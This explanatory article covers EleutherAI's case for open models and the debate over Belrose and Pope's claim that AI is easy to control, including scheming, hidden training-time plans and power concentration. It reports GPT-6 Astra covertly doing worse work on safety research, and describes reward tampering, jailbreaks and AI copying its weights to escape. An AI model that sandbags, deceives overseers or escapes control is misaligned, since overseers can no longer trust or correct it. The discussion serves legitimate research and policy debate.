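# Nora Belrose and EleutherAI on open weights, controllability and power concentration

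## EleutherAI and its case for open research

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that trains large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind ChatGPT, and publishes them for anyone to use and study. Its *Staff* page lists Stella Biderman as executive director and Nora Belrose as head of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. In 2023 Belrose and Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who is not listed there, published an essay titled "AI is easy to control". She has argued that a small group using obedient AI to hold lasting power is a greater danger than AI that turns on its makers, and, with reservations, that publishing models helps prevent that concentration of power. Her critics, many of them writing on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites that regularly cover AI risk, answer that advanced systems may be much harder to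 control than she thinks, and that criminals as well as researchers can use a published model. Biderman and EleutherAI also defend publishing models, mostly for reasons that do not depend on Belrose being right about control.

### What an open model contains

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), which are billions of numbers in a large model. Developers set the weights by gradient descent. The model predicts the next word of real text, the training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and this repeats a huge number of times. A model is closed if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers can only send in text and get text back.

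A model has open weights when anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Open-source AI also comes with the training data, code and method. Many people use "open source" for both. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) listed Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models as open weights and EleutherAI's Pythia as open source. He placed NVIDIA's Nemotron models somewhere between, since NVIDIA publishes much but not all of their data.

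A researcher who downloads a Qwen model and finds that it does well on a set of exam questions can repeat the test next year on exactly the same weights. Customers of a closed service cannot count on this. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. The researcher can also read every probability the model computes and every internal state. But she cannot find out whether the exam questions were in the training data, so the model may have scored well by recalling them. Michaelov and colleagues, one of whom works at EleutherAI, conclude that open weights are enough for testing and comparing models, but only sometimes enough for explaining how they work internally.

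In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on a text collection called the Pile and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. The eight models trained on each version received the same text in the same order. For each of the 16 models, the team published 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and a tool that rebuilds the exact batch of text used at each training step. Outsiders can therefore establish what text a Pythia model had been trained on by a given point and what it could do then.

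Alignment means that an AI system tries to do what its operators, or people generally, want. Controllability is how reliably developers can make a system behave as they intend. Misuse is harm that people direct a system to cause, as distinct from harm it causes against its operators' wishes. Concentration of power means that a few people, firms or governments gain control that others cannot check. People could still misuse a perfectly controllable system or use it to concentrate power.

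### From a chat server to an institute

In 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a larger language model than any before it, but did not release the weights. Connor Leahy was spending the pandemic on a chat server for machine-learning enthusiasts. In *Episode 3* of the Open Source Initiative's AI podcast, he recalled suggesting that it would be fun to build such a model, and someone replying, "This, but unironically." Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI that July as a server on the chat platform Discord. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, who wanted a comparable model that the public could use and examine, so that its dangers would not stay hidden.

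Computing power was the main obstacle. Google lent the volunteers its own chips through an academic programme, and later the cloud company CoreWeave let them train on new machines in return for help testing the hardware. EleutherAI therefore relied on companies' hardware from the beginning to build its public alternative to corporate models, and Biderman later raised this dependence with the US Senate.

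EleutherAI released the Pile, more than 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, weighted towards scientific and technical writing, at the end of 2020. GPT-Neo and GPT-J followed in 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, in early 2022. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, believed it to be the largest model of its type with public weights. They also give a good example of research that public data made possible. Razeghi and colleagues had counted how often particular sums occur in the Pile and found that GPT-J did much better on the frequent ones, which suggests that some of its apparent skill at arithmetic came from having seen those sums in training. Black and colleagues saw no reason why GPT-3 should be different, but they could not check because OpenAI had not released its training data.

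Volunteers with full-time jobs could not keep this up, and in early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute headed by Biderman. The Decoder reported in *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* that the institute had 20 full-time staff and that its funders included Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, Lambda, Canva and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Leahy left to concentrate on alignment. Other organisations were publishing large models by then, so the institute shifted from building larger ones to studying how models work and how to test them.

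Pythia was part of that turn. Biderman and colleagues used it for three experiments that would not have been possible with final weights alone. In the first, they found that a passage's position in the training data does not affect the chance that a model memorises it. Memorised passages were spread randomly through the training run at a steady rate, so a developer cannot keep a model from memorising a sensitive text just by placing it earlier or later. In the second, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose terms were common in the data after about 65,000 steps (45% of the way through training). Smaller models mostly did not show this effect. In the third, they retrained the last 7% or 21% of some runs with most of the masculine pronouns switched to feminine ones, and the resulting models showed less gender bias on a targeted test.

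Copyright takedown notices forced copies of the Pile offline, and in June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released a replacement. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it either in the public domain or under licences that let anyone reuse it, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it. The models performed about as well as the first and second Llama models of the same size and a similar computing budget. This supports the claim that a developer can lawfully publish its whole training set and still get a competent small model. Those Llama models date from 2023, however, so the result doesn't show that such a developer could match the best models of 2025. Kandpal and colleagues also concede that some copyrighted text has probably slipped in, since people repost works under licences they had no right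 to grant.

### Scientific reasons and reasons about power

EleutherAI distinguishes open products from an open process, and the 2022 paper by Phang and colleagues is about the process. Nearly all of EleutherAI's discussion took place in channels that anyone could read and join. Phang and colleagues credit this with faster collaboration, franker talk about failed experiments, and newcomers who went from no research background to leading projects within weeks. Their evidence is their own experience at one laboratory, with no comparison group, and they call the stories about newcomers anecdotal. In 2025 EleutherAI ran a summer programme with no budget, which drew more than 500 applications, accepted 142 people and still had 99 of them active at the end. It produced at least four workshop papers.

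The paper acknowledges the drawbacks of open research. Volunteers lose interest and leave work unfinished. Better-funded groups can read an idea in a public channel and publish it first without credit, a risk the authors decided to accept. A more serious problem is research that could do harm as well as good. EleutherAI could deliberate for months about releasing a model, but it could not screen conversations that were public as soon as someone typed them, so it relied on community norms.

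The scientific case for releasing the models themselves is that training is very expensive but happens once, while experiments on the finished model are cheap, so one group can pay for the training and many poorer ones can do the research. EleutherAI's *why release a large language model*, an early statement of policy, adds that interpretability work needs the model itself and that some abilities only appear in large models. These arguments hold regardless of who has power over AI. But a company could also satisfy them by vetting researchers and lending them the weights, so the case for releasing the weights to everyone needs a further premise.

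EleutherAI gave two arguments for open release. The first was that withholding models was futile. EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed how simple the recipe was, and that if volunteers on donated machines could follow it, so could any serious bad actor. The second argument was about power. Black and colleagues observed that people who wanted models kept private proposed that others stop using them, but did not propose to stop themselves. They wrote that the companies and governments able to pay for training are "overwhelmingly more likely to do large scale harm" than a random individual.

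That comparison is weaker than it looks because a release reaches everybody, so the relevant individual is the most dangerous person with a computer, not a random one. EleutherAI in effect accepts this in its policy statement, where it assumes that the worst 1% of dangerous actors cause nearly all the damage. It then argues that withholding a model is futile because those actors can build their own. That was plausible for a state building a model of GPT-3's class, but it is much less plausible for someone with bad intentions and little money, and becomes even less so as training costs rise.

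In late 2023, Biderman made the institute's case to politicians in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a written statement for the AI Insight Forum meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer convened. She began by saying that companies had stopped sharing their research and that some suspended the accounts of researchers who probed their models' limits. She argued that safety filters on commercial products did more to make models look safe than to make them safe, and that outsiders could not examine the models underneath. Her example of the harm done by privatisation was Minerva, a 2022 Google model for mathematics that mathematicians were not allowed to use. Academics who had helped Google build a successor lost access to it when the project ended. EleutherAI was reproducing Minerva in the open, and academics at more than a dozen universities had written to the institute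 about this work.

Biderman asked for more Department of Energy funding for AI research and for a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power. She reported that no American university had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. She also asked for clear law on copyright and training data, because organisations that wanted to be open were holding back for fear of lawsuits. In places she overstated her case. Public data alone does not make questions of reliability and controllability "very easy to answer", as her own institute's interpretability work shows, though her complaint about secrecy does not depend on that claim.

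Biderman's statement discusses power in terms of accountability and who gets to do research. It does not raise Belrose's concern that a few people might seize permanent control through AI. The closest argument on EleutherAI's website is in *Naomi Saphra*, an interview with a community member. Saphra describes a choice between one company eventually monopolizing the models that shape the world and a commitment to public, open-source models.

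### The limits EleutherAI set itself

EleutherAI did not favour publishing everything. Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that it never had, and that people who thought otherwise had confused it with neighbouring groups. In the policy statement, EleutherAI gave the example of a quadrillion-parameter model, thousands of times larger than GPT-3, which it would not release because nobody could know what it might do. Leahy has also written that under his leadership the group released nothing that would advance the frontier of capability, and that it delayed or withheld some discoveries because spreading them could do harm. The first claim fits the record, as GPT-NeoX-20B was only the thirteenth-largest model of its type when it appeared. The second is hard to assess because he did not say what the discoveries were.

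Because of these limits, EleutherAI's policy suits only developers who follow others. EleutherAI reasoned that a model of GPT-3's class was safe enough to publish because GPT-3 had been in use for some time without catastrophe. This reasoning depended on someone else having already deployed a comparable closed model. Black and colleagues acknowledged this when they wrote that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". The argument does not settle whether a leading company should publish its best model.

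By late 2026 EleutherAI was no longer a main supplier of large open models. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases, from LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026, includes none of its work. EleutherAI now reports 15 full- and part-time staff and a dozen or so regular volunteers, and still works mainly through the public Discord server. It maintains open datasets and training software, studies how abilities develop during training, and looks for safeguards that still work after someone downloads and retrains a model, as in the Deep Ignorance study of filtering dangerous material out of training data. In its mission statement, EleutherAI still argues that independent researchers must be able to study AI systems and that decisions about the future of these systems should not rest with the employees of a handful of companies.

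The same statement calls the technology "potentially dangerous", but Belrose's posts on how dangerous it is give her own views, not the institute's. On the EA Forum, she gives her EleutherAI job title but argues for herself and her co-author. Leahy, a founder of EleutherAI, held nearly the opposite view of control from Belrose's. He told the Open Source Initiative that a robot sent to fetch coffee would fight anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could not fetch coffee while off, and that sooner or later someone would build a truly dangerous system. He wanted models published so that researchers could get to work before that happened.

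## The argument that AI is easy to control

Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, which they called "a tail risk worth considering". The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes the main passages of their essay in the course of disagreeing with it. Belrose had published much of the reasoning that September, in an EA Forum post against a government moratorium on training more capable models. The argument has four premises:

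1. Developers can read and change every weight in an AI system, which nobody can do with a human brain.
2. Gradient descent acts on all of those weights, so it tends to remove a hidden scheme that does not improve the system's performance in training.
3. Simple reward signals in the brain already give nearly all humans certain values, so developers should be able to instil values in AI with richer signals and better tools.
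4. Each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next, up to very high levels of capability.

Belrose and Pope conclude that even superhuman AI will remain "much more controllable than humans for the foreseeable future". This comparison alone is not enough to support their 1% estimate. People are not very controllable, and we survive the worst of them partly because no single person can overpower everyone else. A far more capable AI system could be easier to control than a person and still be too dangerous to release. Belrose has also said that the 1% excludes misuse.

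### Changing the weights without understanding them

Belrose and Pope call AI systems "white boxes", meaning that developers can read and change everything inside them, whether or not anyone understands it. Brains are black boxes by comparison, because scanners pick up blood flow and electrical activity, and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Parents can therefore only influence children from the outside, through example, reward and punishment. This works fairly well, though children sometimes disobey. AI developers can use gradient descent to make a behaviour more likely. They can also wipe the system's memory and repeat a test exactly, or stop it partway through its reasoning and restore an earlier version.

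Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that having the weights is very different from understanding them. He expected researchers to work out eventually what goes on inside AI systems, but thought they would learn how to make the systems much more capable before they learned how to align them. Pope, speaking only for himself, replied that this missed the point, because gradient descent improves behaviour even if the person running it has no idea how the system works. Belrose gave a similar answer to another critic on the EA Forum. She wrote that running gradient descent costs almost nothing and is sufficient for "good-enough alignment", while her own interpretability research is "icing on the cake".

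The reply is fair, but Belrose had invited the misunderstanding in September, when she wrote that people can "analyze and manipulate" such programs "at essentially no cost". They are easy to manipulate but hard to analyse. Byrnes points out that if an airliner tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can soon explain why, whereas it might take decades to explain why a language model answered "apple" and not "banana". The premise therefore means that developers have a powerful way to change behaviour, but they still have to judge the result mostly by testing.

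Users can also get models to break their developers' rules with prompts called jailbreaks. Belrose and Pope do not count jailbreaks as evidence against controllability, because a jailbreak is a way for a person to control an AI. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who commented under Byrnes's post, did not understand this argument. He argued that if a developer wants a model never to produce racist text and a user can get some with a little effort, the developer has failed to control the model, even though the user has succeeded. Marks is right that this is a failure of controllability. But a jailbroken model is following a user and has no plan of its own, so jailbreaks are weak evidence about the kind of extinction risk that the 1% covers.

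### What gradient descent removes

The argument depends mostly on the premise about hidden schemes. Belrose and Pope expect gradient descent to make an AI system less likely to secretly plan to kill you, because the circuitry behind such a plot could be used to improve performance instead. Belrose added in September that gradient descent favours the simplest solution that performs well, and that "secret murder plots aren't actively useful" for earning better human feedback.

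A small model can illustrate when this works, though its numbers are invented and no real system is this simple. Let the model's output be y = ax + b·g(x), where ax is the correct answer and b·g(x) is a hidden part that interferes with it. We fix a at its correct value and start b at 1. The training error for each input is half the square of the gap between y and the target, so its gradient with respect to b is (y − target)·g(x). If g(x) is zero on every training input, this gradient is also zero, and gradient descent does not change b. Only weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces it. At a rate of 0.0001 per step, b falls to 0.9999^10,000, or about 37% of its starting value, after 10,000 steps.

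Let g(x) equal 1 on a tenth of the training inputs, and let each training step move b by 0.01 times the average gradient. If the hidden part makes those answers worse, training almost eliminates it. But if the graders mistakenly give the best marks to ax + 1 on exactly those inputs, the hidden part raises the score and training preserves it. Training would also create the hidden part if b started at 0, since b would end up in the same place.

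| Hidden part during training | What acts on b | b after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never active | Weight decay only | 0.37 |
| Active on a tenth of inputs, lowers the score | Gradient and weight decay both shrink it | 0.00002 |
| Active on a tenth of inputs, raises the score | Gradient pushes it towards 1, weight decay towards 0 | 0.91 |

Belrose and Pope are right about a scheme that lowers the system's performance. The illustration is too pessimistic about a scheme that lies dormant throughout training, because b has no other function. In a real network the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so training that improves one skill may well disrupt a dormant plan that relies on the same weights. How strong this effect is in a large network is an empirical question.

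Marks worried about the case where the hidden part raises the score. He thought a reward based on human judgement would favour answers that look good to the judges over answers that are good. A system could earn a higher score by slipping in errors that its overseers miss, or by tampering with the sensors they rely on. Training would not favour such tricks until the system was capable enough to succeed at them, so they might appear suddenly in a more capable model. Marks also imagined a model that knows its overseers press a thumbs-up button when they are happy. If the two always occur together in training, he saw no obvious reason why the model would come to value the happiness rather than the button.

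### Human values as evidence

Belrose's September post partly answers Marks. She wrote that the brain's reward signals are easy to trick and simple enough to fit in the genome, yet they reliably produce people who feel empathy for their friends, care for their children and want revenge on those who harm them. "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system," she wrote. AI developers already have more elaborate signals than the brain's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the first model to score well by those predictions.

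In response to the comparison with humans, Marks said that many people become addicted to things, which looked to him like the thumbs-up problem. Belrose's own list of what the human reward system reliably produces includes revenge as well as empathy, and no developer would want a powerful AI to seek revenge. The human case is evidence that simple rewards can produce stable values, but it is much weaker evidence that the people choosing the rewards will get the values they intended.

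Byrnes doubted that the comparison was relevant. He thinks the innate drives behind compassion would take perhaps hundreds of lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and that nobody knows what those lines are. Human feedback instead captures what adults prefer. It can teach a model an adult's sense of humour without reproducing the brain signals that make a baby laugh. Belrose answered that she had only meant that developers update an AI's circuitry directly, as the reward system updates the brain's. Narrowing the analogy this way makes it defensible, but the case for good values then depends on how well human feedback works in practice.

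Soares made a different objection, that the hard part is making AI care about what humans want. He had never doubted that it would be able to figure this out. He thought motives that match ours in training could diverge from ours once the system became more capable, much as humans, whom evolution shaped to reproduce, invented birth control. Pope rejected the analogy because evolution and gradient descent work too differently for one to predict the other, and Marks agreed that it misleads in many respects. Pope also said that Soares had misread the essay, which was about the order in which an AI learns things. He and Belrose argued that human values are easy to learn and to connect to decisions, so an AI should acquire them before it is capable of destroying civilisation. If that order holds, they argued, the AI will want to stay moral as it improves. Evidence that current models understand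 moral questions supports the claim that human values are easy to learn, but does not show how firmly that understanding governs what the models do.

### From one generation to the next

Marks was very optimistic about language models that are not much smarter than the smartest humans. He worried about far smarter systems working where people could not easily monitor them, and was unsure whether Belrose and Pope meant to cover these. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher in the same thread, pointed out that they did, and quoted their claim that each controllable generation can help control the next.

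Greenblatt accepted the claim if each generation can ensure that its successor is aligned in a fairly strong sense. But he said people might only manage to monitor and audit the new systems closely enough to get useful work from them while denying them any chance to cause a catastrophe. That could work for several generations and then fail. For example, AI systems might all be secretly misaligned once they pass human ability, and turn on people as soon as their tasks become too hard for a human to check. Marks agreed and guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope. He asked them for an argument beyond a feeling that gradual trial and error should work.

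In her September post, Belrose argued that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from a fast takeoff, a sudden jump in capability that leaves little time to correct mistakes. She thought this unlikely because each further gain in performance takes a much larger increase in computing power. If progress is gradual, each system is only modestly more powerful than the last, and developers can use well-tested older systems to help align it. She later agreed with a forecast that AI would go from matching professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them in less than a year, provided that "far" meant something like five times better. She did not regard this as a fast takeoff in the sense that matters, but it would leave developers only months to use older systems to help align any new ones between those two levels.

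For the 1% estimate to hold, each handover must also be very safe. If there were ten handovers, for example, with equal and independent chances of failure, each could have only about a 0.1% chance of failing. A 1% chance each would bring the total risk to nearly 10%. Even before the chain of handovers begins, Greenblatt put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from AI of merely human ability at roughly 15% on the default path, because companies would run huge numbers of copies at high speed. He was more hopeful about using such systems for safety research if developers could secure a delay of one to three years at a critical point.

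### Other kinds of AI, and control that nobody uses

Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to resemble a brain more than a language model, and asked Belrose and Pope to disown their essay if he turns out to be right. A brain keeps changing as it thinks, whereas the language models of 2023 kept the same weights after training. If a brain-like system learns something while in use, its developers can't be sure that their earlier tests still apply. Byrnes added that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it, so the premise about hidden schemes does not seem to hold for brains. He suspects the reason is that the brain edits desires with a cruder method than gradient descent.

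Belrose "flatly" denied that the argument depends on language models. She said it applies to almost any system whose developers align it by adjusting its circuitry directly. Developers could let the system keep learning during the tests and see what happens, she argued, and instability in that kind of learning damages capabilities as well as alignment. She also asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire. Her testing proposal would probably deal with small changes, such as the effect of reading a newspaper. Byrnes was concerned with larger changes, because he expects AI systems to spend years teaching themselves new jobs, in more combinations than anyone could test beforehand.

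Byrnes's other main objection applies even if Belrose and Pope are right about the technology. He argued that some people will not use an easy method of control even if one exists. He expected someone to build an AI that pursues a goal relentlessly, whether to get rich, to win a war, out of curiosity, or because they think it is wrong to create only servants. He considered a takeover likely even if control is easy. Belrose excluded misuse from the 1% estimate and expected well-behaved AI to keep rogue AI in check. But a businessman who builds a relentless money-making AI and loses control of it has not directed it to harm anyone. If the 1% excludes him too, it covers only AI whose makers try competently to control it, and the risk to the world as a whole must be higher.

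### The dispute over counting arguments

Critics also gave reasons to expect scheming, which means that an AI behaves well in training as part of a hidden plan to gain power later. AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had described a "counting argument" for it in a report. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a motive to scheme, while a system that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that perform well, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

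Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example was a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, even though almost none of the functions that fit those examples give correct answers to other sums. Ordinary training avoids networks that fit their training data perfectly and fail on everything else, and researchers found such networks by deliberately rewarding failure. Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

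Carlsmith welcomed the challenge but thought it proved less than they claimed. If Bob lives in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, it is reasonable to guess he ate Chinese food on Saturday. Learning that he prefers golf to the town's many cinemas does not change that guess much. Similarly, evidence that training avoids one numerous kind of bad network does not show that it avoids schemers, unless someone can explain what the two have in common. A schemer, after all, might pursue the same goal in training and afterwards. Matthew Barnett agreed that the counting argument was weak, but he raised a simpler possibility on the EA Forum, that developers might reward scheming by accident. Belrose answered that she saw no need to address this without a concrete proposal of how it would happen.

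### Evidence on how well training works

Belrose's main evidence in September 2023 was that human feedback had turned unruly language models into helpful assistants. A commenter under Soares's post agreed that this was some evidence, reasoning that GPT-4 both understands and carries out users' requests, and that people would take similar help from a stranger as some sign of goodwill. The commenter did not call the evidence strong, because later systems might be much harder to align and GPT-4 might conceivably be behaving well only to get through training.

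A later result fits Belrose and Pope's argument less well. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks described as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks described as research into making AI more capable. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many such tasks. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

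The premise about gradient descent can still hold if the behaviour came with something that raised the training score, or if training included too few such tasks to correct it. The step from one generation to the next is harder to defend, because it requires AI systems to work honestly on controlling their successors. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, and one behaviour in one model is far from a plan to seize power. Yet a developer who relied on a model with this behaviour for safety research could get poor results without knowing why.

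Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety (September 2026) in *AISN #81*. He also puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. These views are consistent if models become harder to control as they grow more capable, or if people fail to exercise control. Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate depends on ruling out the first possibility and setting aside much of the second.

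## Why controllable AI could concentrate power

If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the harm they cause depends largely on who those owners are. In late 2023 the self-described AI optimists, whose most prominent members were Belrose and Pope, wrote that the question was no longer how to control AI "but rather who will control it".

The worry that controllable AI could concentrate power depends on two premises, that AI systems will obey their owners and that a few owners will have far better systems than everyone else. If everyone had an equally capable and equally obedient system, the balance of power between people might hardly change. Pope (2023) argued for both premises in *AI is centralizing by default; let’s not make it worse*. He wrote the essay for an EA Forum debate about an AI pause, which Belrose's September post opposed.

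### Why Pope expects centralisation

Pope compares the ways people control one another with the ways developers control AI.

| Method | Used on people | Used on AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: changing what someone sees or hears | Offers, threats, arguments and emotional appeals | Developers control everything the system receives, and can try many prompts without its knowing |
| Training: changing how someone learns | Parenting, schooling and propaganda, which affect only a small part of a person's experience | Developers choose the data and the rewards, then test the result in millions of situations |
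| Changing someone's thinking directly | Rare and crude, such as getting a person drunk, and mostly against the law | Researchers commonly alter a system's internal activity |

He expects the gap to widen because AI systems are cheap and easy to experiment on and have no rights. Spending $50 million to make one person perfectly obedient would be a poor investment, but spending it to do the same to an AI system would be well worth it because the owner could copy the result. Part of this advantage comes from AI systems' lack of rights, so it would shrink if governments gave them legal protections.

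Pope conceded that people have had millennia of practice at controlling one another. He still thought GPT-4 might be roughly as controllable as a person, noting that it worked for OpenAI practically all the time without pay. That is weak evidence of controllability, since a calculator also works without pay. It would be stronger evidence if the system had aims of its own.

On hidden goals, Pope argued that neural networks favour short circuits, because a short circuit can sit at many different depths in a network and so more settings of the weights produce it. A system that starts from an arbitrary goal and then works out that it should behave well would need a longer circuit than one that simply behaves well. Pope said only that the evidence was consistent with this. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, expects natural selection to favour AI systems that gather resources and copy themselves.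 Pope replied that selection of this kind is much weaker, step for step, than gradient descent, and that developers can inspect training data for anything that encourages self-copying. Developers can do this, but competition might also reward companies that inspect their data less carefully.

Pope saw each OpenAI assistant up to GPT-4 as more robustly aligned than the last, and knew of no strong reason for the trend to reverse. A commenter replied that the trend would reverse as soon as a system was able to reverse it. Unlike a prisoner in a concrete cell, an AI system running on ordinary software can look for security holes, copy its own weights and edit itself. Pope granted that the ability to escape onto the internet counts against controllability, but thought the other considerations outweighed it. He also agreed that AI systems would be good at controlling themselves and each other,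 and took this as another reason to expect centralisation. GPT-6 Astra, which covertly did worse work on safety research, has since been at least one exception to the alignment trend.

Another commenter proposed keeping the most capable systems in known locations, cut off from outside networks, with plans of their power supplies on file. This would make AI easier to control by making escape harder, but it would also leave fewer people in charge of the hardware, which could add to the concentration of power Pope fears.

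His premise about large developers rests on scale. AI systems become more capable when developers make them bigger, train them for longer or give them more computing power, so richer developers have an advantage. Investors have behaved as if he were right. OpenAI and Anthropic took more than 60% of the venture capital committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). But investors can be wrong about who will stay ahead, and Axios reported that sudden American enthusiasm for open models was already putting their expected returns in doubt.

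The economics writer Noah Smith had pointed out that an AI system costs far less to run than to train, so once it has a skill, its owner can offer that skill to everyone cheaply. Pope took this counterargument very seriously and expected cheap access to be one of the main limits on centralisation. That depends on owners offering the skill to everyone, so he thought rules that created lasting inequality in who may use the best AI were among the most dangerous.

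He was worried because today's societies rely on people having roughly similar intelligence whatever their wealth. He argued that governments, companies and rich individuals will eventually be able to turn money directly into "extremely loyal intelligence", and that beyond some level of centralisation a society probably does not recover. In unfree countries, AI could read everyone's messages and decide whom to imprison. GPT-4 was already good enough to spot forbidden opinions, and the main obstacle was collecting the messages. For free countries, he imagined an attacker who builds a model of how a particular person learns, finds a series of experiences that changes the model's beliefs, and then arranges those experiences for the person. He doubted that any existing model was suitable for this. The surveillance example is more convincing because censors and informers are expensive and sometimes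 refuse orders, and a government could replace many of them with technology that existed in 2023.

### A pause in some countries

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose called her opposition to an AI pause "disjunctive". She thought a worldwide pause was very unlikely and would be bad if it happened, so a critic has to answer both arguments.

Belrose expected only some countries to join a pause, because each would gain economic and military advantages by refusing, or by joining and cheating. The researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for laboratories in other countries, perhaps remotely. Alignment researchers in the pausing countries would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. She compared this with the years before GPT-3, when the field had no general-purpose system to study and, in her view, produced little of use. When challenged, she said she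 did not literally expect a return to those days, but did expect considerably worse research.

Computer chips would keep improving during a pause, because most pause proposals did not cover them. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all of this added computing power at once. Belrose feared that this would cause a fast takeoff, in which one or a handful of AI systems suddenly gained immense power.

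The same formula gives a much smaller jump after a six-month pause, when progress in chips would add about 15%. Training methods would probably improve too. Matthew Barnett, who also wrote for the debate, cited an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance in computer vision had halved about every nine months. If that rate applied during the pause, the two improvements together would give developers the equivalent of about 1.8 times as much computing power, which is a noticeable jump but far smaller than 16 times.

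Belrose expects gradual progress because computing power has diminishing returns, which she described as a power law. These diminishing returns also weaken her argument that a long pause could end in a dangerous jump. Suppose an AI system's error rate is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computing power and the exponent is chosen for illustration. Sixteen times as much computing power then cuts the error rate by only 13%. Diminishing returns would therefore make a jump after a pause smaller, though it might still be dangerous, because a small drop in error can sometimes greatly change what a system can do.

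Pope disagreed with Belrose about how pauses affect power. He thought a pause covering all the leading laboratories would very likely reduce centralisation, because others could catch up, while one covering half of them would probably increase it. He also guessed that slower hardware progress would help smaller developers. Belrose referred readers to his essay for the danger of tyranny under a global pause, but Pope explicitly refused to equate regulation with centralisation. If he is right about scale, a race without any pause also concentrates power.

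### A pause everywhere

Belrose thought a global pause would very likely need a global authority to enforce it, and that this authority could become a permanent tyranny. In the comments, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if a global pause were established. She put the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%, so she considered tyranny the much larger risk.

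On those figures, even a pause that removed all the alignment risk would be worthwhile only if an alignment catastrophe were 15 to 40 times as bad as tyranny. With Greenblatt's estimate of roughly 15% for catastrophic misalignment, that ratio falls to between 2 and 2.7. The calculation leaves out the chance of tyranny without a pause, which Pope's essay gives reason to take seriously. If obedient AI carried, say, a 20% risk of permanent tyranny (an invented number) and a pause removed that risk, the pause would raise the overall risk of tyranny by only 10 to 20 percentage points.

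Barnett explained how a pause meant to be short could last. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI for more than ten extra years with no fixed end date. Governments might write a ban into law, as many have for human cloning, or keep extending a temporary one. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months and became part of a complete phase-out. Regulators could also ask developers to prove that their systems are safe, which he doubted anyone could do for decades. A longer pause would also lead people to expect a bigger jump when it ended, giving them more reason to prolong it.

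Belrose argued that keeping up such a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state, but called this conclusion uncertain. Countries cannot agree to abolish tax havens, and the rewards for breaking a ban on AI would be much greater. Belrose estimated that training human-level AI might eventually take about 10^24 arithmetic operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. A ban that raised chip prices by 1,000% might hold for only a decade before ordinary progress brought prices back down. Better training methods can come from small experiments and published ideas, so preventing such improvements would mean policing speech.

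One commenter thought global totalitarianism extremely unlikely, since people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause before accepting it. This answers the 30–40% estimate well if governments can still make that choice when the time comes. Barnett's example of human cloning also gives his critics some support, because bans on it have lasted for years without a world government, although cloning offers countries much less than AI does. Barnett conceded that a brief pause might be beneficial. Another critic suggested a moratorium that would allow particular kinds of AI once experts had judged them safe, much as a ban on nuclear tests can still allow laboratory work.

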